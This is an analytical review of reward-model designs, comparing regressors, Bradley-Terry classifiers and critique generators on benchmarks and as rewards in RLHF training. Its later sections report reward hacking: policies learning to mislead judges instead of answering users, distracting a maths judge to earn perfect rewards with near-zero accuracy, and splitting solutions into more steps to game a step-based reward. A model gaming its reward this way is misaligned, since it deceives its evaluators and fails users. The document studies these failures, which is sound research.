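Leaderboards rank well over a hundred reward models, but they can't show which design is most accurate, because the entries usually also differ in backbone, size and training data, any of which can matter more than design. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models as regression reward models on the same ratings (*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*). Accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 72.4% to 88.1% among backbones with 7 to 10 billion parameters. About half of the leaderboard's top 30 entries in December 2024 used a Llama 3 backbone, so the top ranks partly reflected which backbone developers preferred.

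Training data can also raise a model's benchmark score for reasons that have little to do with quality. In October 2024, the best model by Wang and colleagues trailed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by 5.7 points on RewardBench's harder chat questions. The gap was at most 2.2 points on the subsets labelled by people, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training mix included data that GPT-4 had judged, so the model had probably learned GPT-4's preferences.

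### How the benchmarks score a reward model

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, and a reward model gets a task right if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one or, if it works pairwise, picks the chosen answer as better. In the running example, scores of 4 for B and 1 for A would count the same as −2 and −6, or 2.9 and 2.6. The benchmark therefore doesn't test calibration, which is the main thing a regressor learns beyond how to order the answers.

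Accuracy in each category is the share of tasks the model gets right, except that the reasoning category gives maths and code equal weight. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four categories, and guessing would score 50%. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, a score near 93% has a standard error of about half a point, so gaps of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance.

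The benchmark also has known defects. In its maths tasks, the chosen answers put the result in a box and the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer", so a model could pick the right answer from the formatting alone. The best score rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% that December, and *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* suggests that only about 95% of the labels may be correct. But when Ahrabian and colleagues sampled 50 of the tasks that their ten best models missed most often, a majority of three annotators agreed with the official label on 98% of them. Their best model scored only 88.1%, though, so these were not necessarily the tasks that higher-scoring models still miss.

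RewardBench 2, from the same team, is harder partly because of its format. In five of its six categories, the chosen answer must outscore three rejected ones, so guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. A model that won each comparison independently with a probability of 0.9 would win all three 73% of the time. Scores are about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, and large leads on the original can nearly disappear. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compiles scores in which INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter classifier, leads another classifier of that size by 95.1 to 90.2 on the original and by 76.5 to 76.1 on RewardBench 2.

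### One backbone and one set of answers

HelpSteer2-Preference was the first dataset to allow a comparison of Bradley-Terry and regression on matched data. For a fair test, Wang and colleagues require that the models learn from the same prompts and answers, that people give each kind of label in the form the model will use, and that the labels be good enough for a difference to show. Several older datasets fail the last condition. Llama 3 70B models trained on them got at most 60% of the harder chat questions right, compared with over 80% after training on HelpSteer2.

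The team used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the backbone for every model and tuned the learning rate for each. The preference data had 6,766 training pairs and 352 validation pairs. The team trained the critique generator to write the annotators' justifications, which end with a statement of which response is better. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent. Its last row is for the backbone without further training, prompted to act as a judge.

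| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Scaled loss, started from the regressor | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
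| The same, after weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Pair classifier, label only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Critique generator | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Untrained backbone, prompted | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |

The best regressor and the best Bradley-Terry classifier trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart, which is a tie. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two matters little as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. The scaled and margin losses both use the strength of preference, but only the scaled loss beats the regular one, by 1.2 points, so how the loss uses that information matters too.

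Starting the classifier from the regressor raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7 with the scaled loss, but that model learned from both ratings and preferences, so it had more training data than either a regressor or a classifier trained alone. The regular and margin losses did not improve on the regressor, scoring 92.7 and 93.0. The final step, weight extrapolation, enlarges the change in weights between the regressor and the finished classifier. The team chose a factor of 1.52 after trying nearly 30 values. The resulting model scored 94.1 and topped the leaderboard on 1 October 2024, but a gain of 0.4 points from such a search could easily be luck.

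### A wider gap on small backbones

Regression and Bradley-Terry no longer tied when Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison on their 40 smaller backbones, which ranged from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They used HelpSteer2's ratings for the regressors and HelpSteer2-Preference for the Bradley-Terry classifiers. The regressor won on 37 of the 40 backbones, with an average lead of 13 points.

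They also report that the gap is much smaller for stronger backbones, naming Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and suggest that it could close at 70 billion parameters. Their published scores barely support this. The gap is 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but 15.8 for Gemma-2-9B, which is above the average, and 28.2 for Falcon3-10B, the largest backbone in the study.

Many of the Bradley-Terry runs seem to have failed. Falcon3-7B got 96.6% of ordinary chat pairs right as a regressor and 50.6% as a Bradley-Terry classifier, which is no better than guessing. The team noticed much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry. Llama 3 8B scored 60.9% here, but a Bradley-Terry model that Dong and colleagues built on it with different preference data averages 84.7%.

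The amount of training differed too. With batches of 64, each Bradley-Terry model made one pass over the pairs, or about 106 updates, including 20 for warm-up. The regressors used the same batch size but made two passes over roughly 20,000 rated answers, or about 600 updates. Their data also included the pairs that people found equally good. Ratings may well work better for a small backbone with a few thousand pairs, but the 13-point gap reflects how hard the classifiers were to train under these conditions more than how accurate the design can be.

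### Why the written justifications lowered accuracy

In the 70-billion-parameter comparison, the critique generator scored 4.6 points lower than the scaled Bradley-Terry classifier. The other rows of the table break that gap into three steps. Ignoring the strength of preferences lowers accuracy by 1.2 points. Reading both answers together and predicting a bare label, instead of scoring each answer separately, lowers it by another 1.5. Writing the full justification before the label accounts for the remaining 1.9.

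Wang and colleagues suggest a reason for each of the last two steps. They suspect that picking the better of two responses is harder than scoring one, because the model must implicitly score both and then compare them. They also suggest that a model trained only on the label can learn why one response is better, perhaps more effectively than by copying the reasons people wrote.

The first explanation can't be complete, because two pairwise judges of the same size, built on Llama 3.1 with other training data, scored 93.3 and 92.7 on RewardBench at the time. The second explanation fits poorly with another of the team's experiments. When they removed the reasons but kept the closing statement that one response is better, accuracy rose only from 88.1 to 88.4. Most of the gain came from shortening that statement to just the label.

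One possible reason is that the training loss covers every token of the target text. Most tokens in a full sentence are easy to predict and carry no information about which response won, while the loss on a one-word target depends only on the verdict. But if that were the only effect, a justification of several sentences should have done far worse than a single sentence. It did only slightly worse, so the reasons it included may have partly offset the effect.

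The full justifications seem to have helped on harder chat, the category closest to the training data, but not on reasoning. They scored 2.2 points higher than the bare label on harder chat and 6.0 points lower on reasoning. Compared with the untrained backbone, they gained 12 points on harder chat and lost about a point on reasoning. The annotators' sentence about the decimals shows why this could happen. It states that B is right and that A gets the comparison backwards, but it shows no working. A model that learns to write such sentences has to determine which answer is right before it starts writing, so writing the sentence doesn't help with the arithmetic.

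Training on up to three different justifications per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1, with nearly all of the gain coming from harder chat tasks. Adding a copy of each pair with the responses in the opposite order added 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues caution that a larger dataset, or one with more structured justifications, could lead to a different conclusion.

### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

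*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers with a critique generator trained on pairs of its own critiques. The training made the critique with the right verdict more probable and the one with the wrong verdict less probable. Every model was built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, which has 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and another on UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic. They tested each model on RewardBench and on held-out pairs from its own dataset. For the critique generator and the prompted backbone, each verdict was decided by a vote over 32 critiques.

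| Training data | Test | Bradley-Terry | Pair classifier | Critique generator | Untrained backbone, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 73 to 74 | 73 to 74 | 73.9 | 67.8 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | below 78.9 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 77.8 |
| UltraInteract | Held-out pairs | about 94 | about 94 | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | below 50 | 70.8 | 87.2 | 76.6 |

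The classifiers match or beat the critique generator on pairs similar to their training data, but do worse than it on unfamiliar pairs. After training on UltraInteract, the Bradley-Terry model does worse than chance on unfamiliar pairs, so it must have learned some cue that favours the wrong answer there. One possible cue is formatting, which differs between right and wrong maths answers in RewardBench.

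Much of the critique generator's lead on general data comes from voting over several critiques. Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench, so a single critique would have scored about 78%, close to the pair classifier. On reasoning, the lead over the pair classifier is 16.4 points, but voting added only 4.9 points on RewardBench for the models trained on UltraInteract, so the critiques themselves must account for most of the difference.

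Mahan and colleagues ran two more experiments that are relevant to the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference. In one, they trained on critiques by a model that had already been told the right answer. The judge did as well as the best critique generator on familiar pairs but fell below the untrained backbone on RewardBench. In the other, they trained on critiques by GPT-4, and accuracy on RewardBench was 70.5%, compared with about 77% after training on the model's own critiques. They suspect that on a new kind of question, a model reasons differently from the critiques it was trained to copy. Human justifications have both drawbacks, since someone other than the model wrote them to explain a choice already made. The 88.1 therefore reflects training to imitate such justifications and is weak evidence about critiques in general.

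### The same preferences with a reasoning model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* extended the comparison in 2025 with a dataset of 40,476 samples, more than four times as large as the previous one. It covers general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed software engineering experience. NVIDIA trained Bradley-Terry classifiers with the scaled loss, and critique generators by reinforcement learning. The critique generators lost reward in proportion to how far their scores were from people's ratings of each answer, and how far their predicted strength of preference was from the actual one, so they learned from the ratings as well as the preferences.

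The team tested on RM-Bench and JudgeBench because it considered RewardBench too flawed and too nearly solved to be useful. For chat questions, RM-Bench creates the rejected answer by inserting an error into a good answer by GPT-4o, sometimes by changing a single word. JudgeBench pairs a right and a wrong answer to a difficult question, both by the same strong model. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The four categories and the first overall score are from RM-Bench.

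| Reward model and backbone | Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 70B instruct | HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.6 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 93.8 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Critique generator, 49B reasoning | HelpSteer2-Preference | 69.9 | 91.2 | 73.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 72.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, 70B instruct | HelpSteer3-Preference | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
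| Critique generator, 70B instruct | HelpSteer3-Preference | 66.7 | 70.8 | 61.0 | 91.4 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Critique generator, 49B reasoning | HelpSteer3-Preference | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, as the backbone, the critique generator scored 6 points lower than the Bradley-Terry classifier on RM-Bench and close to chance on JudgeBench. On JudgeBench's logic questions it scored 45.9%, below chance. It matched the classifier on safety, where judging takes little reasoning.

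The team then switched to a reasoning model that NVIDIA had made by shrinking the same Llama model to 49 billion parameters and training it on reasoning tasks. The critique generator built on it beat the classifier on both benchmarks, even with HelpSteer2-Preference, the dataset on which a critique generator had come last a year earlier. The whole gain was in maths and code. Its chat and safety scores were within a point of the classifier's with the newer dataset, but its chat score was 7.7 points lower with the older one.

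The paper's main comparison shows a smaller gap because it compares the best critique generator with the best classifier on each benchmark, and different subsets of the data suited different benchmarks. The critique generator scores 84.2 on RM-Bench, against 82.4 for the classifier, and 75.1 on JudgeBench, against 73.7. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so its scores have a standard error of more than 2 points. Voting over 32 critiques increases the lead to 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 4.9 on JudgeBench.

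### Differences between kinds of task

Long-form RewardBench tests reward models on answers that run to thousands of tokens. In four of its five categories (open questions, questions about retrieved documents, chat and writing), the model must pick the preferred answer over three rejected ones. In the fifth, reasoning, it chooses between two answers. The critique generators near the top of the ranking are all general-purpose models prompted to judge, while nearly all the classifiers were trained specifically to judge, so the two groups differ in training as well as type.

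Classifiers and prompted models have similar overall accuracy: a 3-billion-parameter Skywork classifier scores 74.9%, GPT-4.1 scores 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 scores 74.4%. On writing, the best classifier scores 83.1% and the best prompted model scores 79.4%. On reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 90.2%, the other prompted models in Huang and colleagues' table score between 70.3% and 80.1%, and the classifiers score between 65.3% and 78.7%. Huang and colleagues report that prompted models do better on reasoning and exceed 90%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only one above 90%.

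The way a model is asked to judge can affect its accuracy as much as the choice of model. Huang and colleagues derived their labels for writing from scores that GPT-4o gave after drawing up weighted criteria for each prompt. When simply asked to choose the best of four texts, GPT-4o agreed with those labels only 56.9% of the time. Critique generators trained specifically to judge were also often wrong. Huang and colleagues tested three, and the best at picking from four answers, Selene-1-Mini, was right 57.3% of the time. Skywork-Critic, with 8 billion parameters, was right 25.1% of the time, mostly because it gave an invalid reply in 69% of the tasks.

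Huang and colleagues planted a single error at different points in answers of different lengths. The generative judges' accuracy depended on both the position of the error and the length of the answer, while changes in length had little effect on the classifiers' accuracy. When the team trained both kinds of model on the same data, the classifiers generalised better across lengths.

On RewardBench 2, scores can differ more between two prompted models from the same developer than between any of the designs compared above. In the maths category, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4%, a result that *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* describes as hard to believe. The same article criticises the benchmark for using only language models to label factuality, safety and focus, which may favour judges that resemble the labelling models.

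### What the design itself contributes

A regressor with one output and a Bradley-Terry classifier can be the same network, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the labels, the loss or the training run. At 70 billion parameters, with the best loss for each, the two are almost equally accurate.

The training data have a much larger effect. With the Bradley-Terry loss and the 70-billion-parameter backbone held fixed, accuracy on RM-Bench ranged from 73.5% after training on only the code part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* to 82.4% after training on only the multilingual part. Length bias also varies with the data. A classifier trained on the English subsets preferred a short right answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but to a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For the multilingual classifier, the figures were 84.7% and 78.3%. Preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer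 than rejected ones in the English subsets, but only 4% longer in the multilingual subset. A classifier trained on the English data is more likely to wrongly prefer an answer like A.

Critiques don't remove the bias toward longer or more elaborately formatted answers. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, the 49-billion-parameter critique generator scored 71.2% and the Bradley-Terry classifier trained on the same dataset scored 71.9%.

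The backbone's earlier training matters about as much as the data. Ahrabian and colleagues got 72.9% on RewardBench from a regressor built on the plain Llama 3.1 8B, and 84.2% from one built on a version that had also learned to imitate example answers. The score fell to 80.2% when that version was trained further with preference training and reinforcement learning before being used as the backbone.

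The critique generator's advantage in maths and code is the difference most likely to come from the reward model's design, because it appears in separate studies with different data. But the 49-billion-parameter comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from writing the critique and how much from a backbone that is better at maths. Separating the two would require training the same reasoning model with a scalar head on the same preferences, and NVIDIA reports no such run.

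## How well each works as the reward in training

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, and benchmark accuracy measures whether that ranking is right. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is always optimal for best-of-n. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO change the policy in proportion to each answer's advantage, so the gaps between scores also matter, and a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy.

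### Why the gaps between scores matter

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3. A second reward model puts them in the same order but scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3. GRPO converts these scores into the following advantages:

| Answer | First model's score | Advantage | Second model's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.66 |
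| Second | 1 | −0.45 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| Third | 2 | +0.45 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| Fourth | 3 | +1.34 | 3 | +1.73 |

Best-of-4 keeps the fourth answer with both reward models, but GRPO makes the third answer more likely with the first model and less likely with the second. Which model is better depends on whether the third answer really is nearly as bad as the first answer.

Some distortions in a reward model's scores don't harm training. *RRC* proves that GRPO's advantages stay the same if the reward model multiplies every answer's true quality by one positive constant and adds another. A regressor that squeezes the whole 0 to 4 scale evenly into the range from 1 to 3 would therefore train the policy just as well under GRPO. Training suffers when the regressor squeezes one part of the scale more than another.

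With a rating regressor, the gap between two responses' rewards is the difference in their predicted ratings. With a Bradley-Terry classifier, the gap reflects how much people agree on which response is better. A pairwise critique generator outputs only a verdict, so developers have to construct the gap themselves.

Training can also be slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the policy's own answers to a prompt. Razin and colleagues call the variance of these scores the reward variance. When it is low, the policy barely changes, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. The minimum time the policy needs to improve by a given amount scales inversely with the cube root of the average reward variance, so cutting that variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time.

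A perfectly accurate reward model can provably train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that misorders almost every pair of answers. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate logit for each possible answer. The inaccurate reward model gives one good answer a far higher score than all the others, so the policy quickly learns to produce it.

Razin and colleagues tested this on real language models, using ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, including a version of ArmoRM that kept the order of answers but gave them closer scores. This version was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy much more slowly than Bradley-Terry models that ordered at most 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of those models even improved the policy more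 than ArmoRM's own scores did. With longer training on an inaccurate model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can also differ from its accuracy on the policy's own answers. One of the Bradley-Terry models, trained only on answers from other language models, correctly ordered 76% of pairs of such answers but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. A model trained only on the policy's answers correctly ordered 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of the policy's, and its reward variance was twice as high. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the best one differed from policy to policy, so no benchmark that leaves out the policy can identify the best reward model for every case.

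### Turning verdicts into rewards

*RRC*, published in August 2026, is named after ranking-based reward construction, a way of turning a critique generator's verdicts into scores. The paper first compared a Bradley-Terry classifier with a pairwise critique generator, both trained on HelpSteer3-Preference with Llama backbones of 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the smaller backbone, the critique generator ranked answers much more accurately on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

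The team then used both as rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, using 7,500 prompts and eight answers per prompt. As in GRAM, the critique generator's score for an answer was the probability it gave that the answer was better than a reference answer. Here the current policy generated the reference by choosing the most probable token at each step.

The main test was AlpacaEval2, in which a language model compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with answers by an older GPT-4 model. The score is the policy's length-adjusted win rate in per cent. The policy started at 27.4 and reached 30.5 with the 3-billion-parameter classifier and 31.4 with the critique generator. Although the critique generator was much better at ranking, the policy trained with it scored only 0.9 points higher than the one trained with the classifier.

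*SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller difference when training a model for Alibaba on a narrower task, judging whether products match shopping searches. The trained model's macro F1, an accuracy measure that weights each relevance class equally, was 77.31 with a scalar reward model and 77.66 with a generative one.

#### Why the probabilities collapse

*RRC* attributes the small gain partly to how writing a critique changes the verdict's probability. If the critique generator has written that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 and that answer B is therefore right, the next token is almost certain to be the letter for B, whether B is slightly better or far better. The model may have been unsure at the start, but that uncertainty affected which critique it wrote and no longer shows in the verdict's probability.

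The team calls this probability collapse. They measured it in a pointwise critique generator trained on the same dataset. Of its verdict probabilities, 42.3% were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9, and 11.7% were in between.

GRPO makes the problem worse. When five answers in a group score close to 1 and three score close to 0, the five get almost the same advantage, however much they differ in quality. When every answer scores close to 1, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, which magnifies meaningless differences. Scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 give the last answer an advantage of −1.73, the same size as that of the outstanding fourth answer in the table above.

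Leaving out the critique avoids the collapse but also removes the reasoning. It raised the AlpacaEval2 score by a point with the smaller reward model and lowered it by 0.7 points with the larger one.

When the team averaged the probability over several critiques, using as many calls to the reward model as their ranking method uses, the policy scored only 30.1. This is surprising because averaging brings back the uncertainty about which critique the model will write, which ought to help. The single reference answer may be part of the reason, since averaging can't help when the reference is much better or much worse than the whole group.

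#### Counting wins

*RRC* replaces the probabilities with counts. In the first version, the critique generator compares every answer in a group with every other, and the reward is

r(x, y) = α · (number of other answers in the group that y beats)

where α is a constant. *RRC* deals with cyclic verdicts by approximating the Kemeny rule, which chooses the order that overrules the fewest votes. It accepts the verdicts with the largest majorities first and discards any later verdict that would complete a cycle. Without this step, the AlpacaEval2 score fell by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 with the larger.

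In the second version, the critique generator compares each answer with anchors, answers generated by a fixed reference policy before training. The reward is α times the number of anchors the answer beats. With eight anchors, a group of eight answers takes 64 comparisons, while the first version takes 28.

The team maintains that both versions preserve the size of the gaps, because a much better answer wins more often. This can't be right for the first version when the verdicts are consistent, because the worst of four answers then has no wins, the next has one, and so on, however far apart they are. Both sets of scores in the opening example would become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the third answer would get +0.45 in both cases.

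Comparing answers with anchors can preserve the gaps in quality between the answers. Suppose there are four anchors, with true qualities of −1, 0.5, 1 and 2. Answers with qualities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 each beat one anchor, and an answer with a quality of 3 beats all four. The advantage of the 0.2 answer is then −0.58, close to the −0.50 it would get from the true qualities.

Anchors can become too easy to beat as the policy improves. Once all the policy's answers to a prompt beat every anchor, they get equal rewards, and GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. *RankBuffer* (2026), a later ranking-based method, keeps its anchors in a buffer and updates it, which should help. It also has a language model write three to five weighted criteria for each prompt before training starts.

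#### What the ranking gained

The table gives results for policies that wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the reward models received only the final answers. Arena-Hard-V2 compares answers to 500 difficult user requests in the same way as AlpacaEval2, and the MATH-500 score is the percentage of maths problems solved.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2, 3B | Arena-Hard-V2, 3B | MATH-500, 3B | AlpacaEval2, 8B | Arena-Hard-V2, 8B | MATH-500, 8B |
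|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry classifier | 30.5 | 7.0 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability after a critique | 31.4 | 7.8 | 44.8 | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no critique | 32.4 | 7.2 | 43.0 | 35.1 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 8.8 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 37.8 | 9.8 | 47.2 | 40.0 | 10.4 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 9.8 | 46.4 | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
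| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 37.5 | 10.2 | 48.4 | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

With one vote per comparison, policies trained on win counts scored 3 to 5 points higher on AlpacaEval2 than policies trained on the verdict probability from the same kind of critique generator. Taking several votes per comparison usually added another point or two. The ranking methods also led on AlpacaEval2 when the policy answered without reasoning first, and when the policy was a Qwen2.5 model. Eight or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and performance levelled off or dropped slightly with 256.

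Rewarding each response for its wins within the group works nearly as well as using anchors, even though it discards the size of the gaps between responses. Evenly spaced rewards may be safer than rewards whose gaps reflect the wrong thing. The constant α can't explain the gains, because GRPO cancels any factor common to all the rewards in a group. α matters only relative to other rewards, such as the one point these policies earned for using the required format, which is probably why results were stable for α between 0.05 and 0.5 but got worse above 1.

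The comparison with the Bradley-Terry classifier is less informative. The critique generator trained on the annotators' written explanations as well as their preferences, while the classifier got only the label for the better answer. The team also never tried ranking with the classifier. They left scalar models out of the test that matched the number of calls, because repeating a scalar model's judgment gives nothing new to vote on. But they could have ranked without voting, by sorting the eight answers by scalar score and rewarding them from 0 to 7, or by counting how many anchors each one outscored. The results therefore show that counting wins is a better way to use this critique generator, but not how much a scalar model would gain from the same method.

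### Which reward models hold up longer

*RRC* saved the policy every 100 steps and reported the version that did best on validation prompts. This hides overoptimisation because the results leave out any later decline.

Early work on overoptimisation used scalar reward models. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against reward models of different sizes and used a separate reference reward model, in place of people, to score the results. The training reward kept rising after the reference score had begun to fall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, treats the gap between the two scores as the measure of overoptimisation. One remedy it suggests is estimating the reward model's uncertainty, often by combining several reward models.

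There is less evidence on regressors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that earlier work had not examined how models that predict several attribute scores relate to reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's flaws). A regressor's training ratings stop at 4, but its linear head can output a 6, so a policy could still optimize for scores that no person would give.

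Two studies from 2026 compare judges that write critiques with judges that don't, and at first sight they contradict each other.

#### When the reference judge reasons

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the reference judge to rate answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict these ratings, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The direct judges resemble regressors, but they kept the language-modelling head, and their reward was derived from the probabilities of the digits. The team trained three policies with these judges, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

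All the policies trained with direct judges ended up badly overoptimised. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Larger judges delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Giving that judge criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt didn't help.

When reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters supplied the reward, gpt-oss-120b's ratings continued to rise. Accuracy on fixed answers would not have predicted this, because the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored only 85.9 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, while the 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8.

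The higher ratings did not mean better answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from a Llama policy with high ratings and found that it had consistently learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked. Its outputs also misled GPT-4.1, their judge for Arena-Hard-V2, where the 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons. Training with reasoning judges had still led to overoptimisation, which the reference judge could no longer detect.

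This result seems to have required judges that had first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone led to the usual fall in reference ratings. Copying the reasoning may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses, so that the small and large judges overrated the same responses. Overoptimisation was also worse with judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning than with judges that wrote 200, and the best reference ratings came from judges that wrote nearly 1,000.

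#### When the reference judge gives only a verdict

Raychev and colleagues found the opposite in creative writing, where their reasoning judges were more accurate but usually trained worse policies. They used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy writes two new answers, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the other. The update uses only the verdict, so neither the gaps between scores nor probability collapse can explain the result.

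Pair classifiers, which judge without written reasoning, trained a better policy than reasoning judges in seven of eight settings. At their best, the policies trained with pair classifiers were ahead by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. By the end of training, policies had fallen from their peak by an average of 60 points with pair classifiers and 130 with reasoning judges.

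Larger policies peaked earlier in training. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when training ended around step 460. A more capable policy may find the judge's weaknesses sooner. Larger judges helped, and the best judge for the 4-billion-parameter policy was a 14-billion-parameter pair classifier.

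More training can make a judge more accurate but less useful as a reward. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but using the 250-step version as the reward produced a better policy.

These results also depend on the reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter model that gave only a verdict. The judges that did best also gave only a verdict. In the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the reference judge reasoned, and the judges that did best had copied its reasoning. In both cases, the winning judges were the ones most like the reference. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that this resemblance affected their own results. When they had a different, larger model compare the best policies from two settings, those trained with pair classifiers won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. Their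 reference judge also gave high ratings to very repetitive writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the policy trained with a pair classifier opened with the same line.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point, the usual defence against overoptimisation, did little in either study. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't prevent the decline with direct judges. Raychev and colleagues used DPO, in which a constant called β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. With a pair classifier as the judge, the policy's best rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100 when they lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002. Much longer training might have shown some harm from the lower β.

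Neither study tested a reward model with a scalar head, so they don't establish whether a policy takes longer to exploit scalar models or critique generators. They do show that written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent exploitation.

Mathematics gives clearer evidence, because one can check the answers without a reference judge. In *ScalePRM* (2025), some policies trained on a generative reward model's scores got perfect rewards while their test accuracy was close to zero. They had learned to distract the judge from the problem it was supposed to assess. Others changed how many steps they divided a solution into, because the reward depended on the share of correct steps. Training with the project's best critique generator still beat training on known correct answers in competition-level mathematics.

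Text with almost no content can also fool judges that write critiques.

### What DeepSeek and NVIDIA use

Technical reports from two leading developers describe switching to critique generators for tasks where a program can't check the answer. Other developers may use different methods.

NVIDIA's best-known reward models of 2024 were regressors and Bradley-Terry classifiers. For the RLHF stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company used a generative reward model that compares pairs of answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) takes a similar approach and describes the reward model in more detail. The reward model is a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, which NVIDIA trained further with the method from HelpSteer3-Preference. It reads a conversation and two answers, reasons about the answers' strengths and weaknesses, scores the helpfulness of each, then ranks them.

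NVIDIA has this judge compare every pair of answers in a group, as in the first version of *RRC*. The separate helpfulness scores could keep some information about the gaps between answers that a count of wins loses. The training prompts come from HelpSteer3, human preference data from Chatbot Arena, and a synthetic safety set.

The policy's outputs quickly grew longer during the RLHF training of *Nemotron 3 Nano*. Most of the added length was in the reasoning before the answer. The judge never read that reasoning, so NVIDIA distinguishes the growth from reward hacking. The team added a bonus for outputs shorter than others in the same group, balanced by a penalty for longer ones. A further bonus for brevity went only to answers that already scored well, so that the policy wouldn't learn to write short, bad answers.

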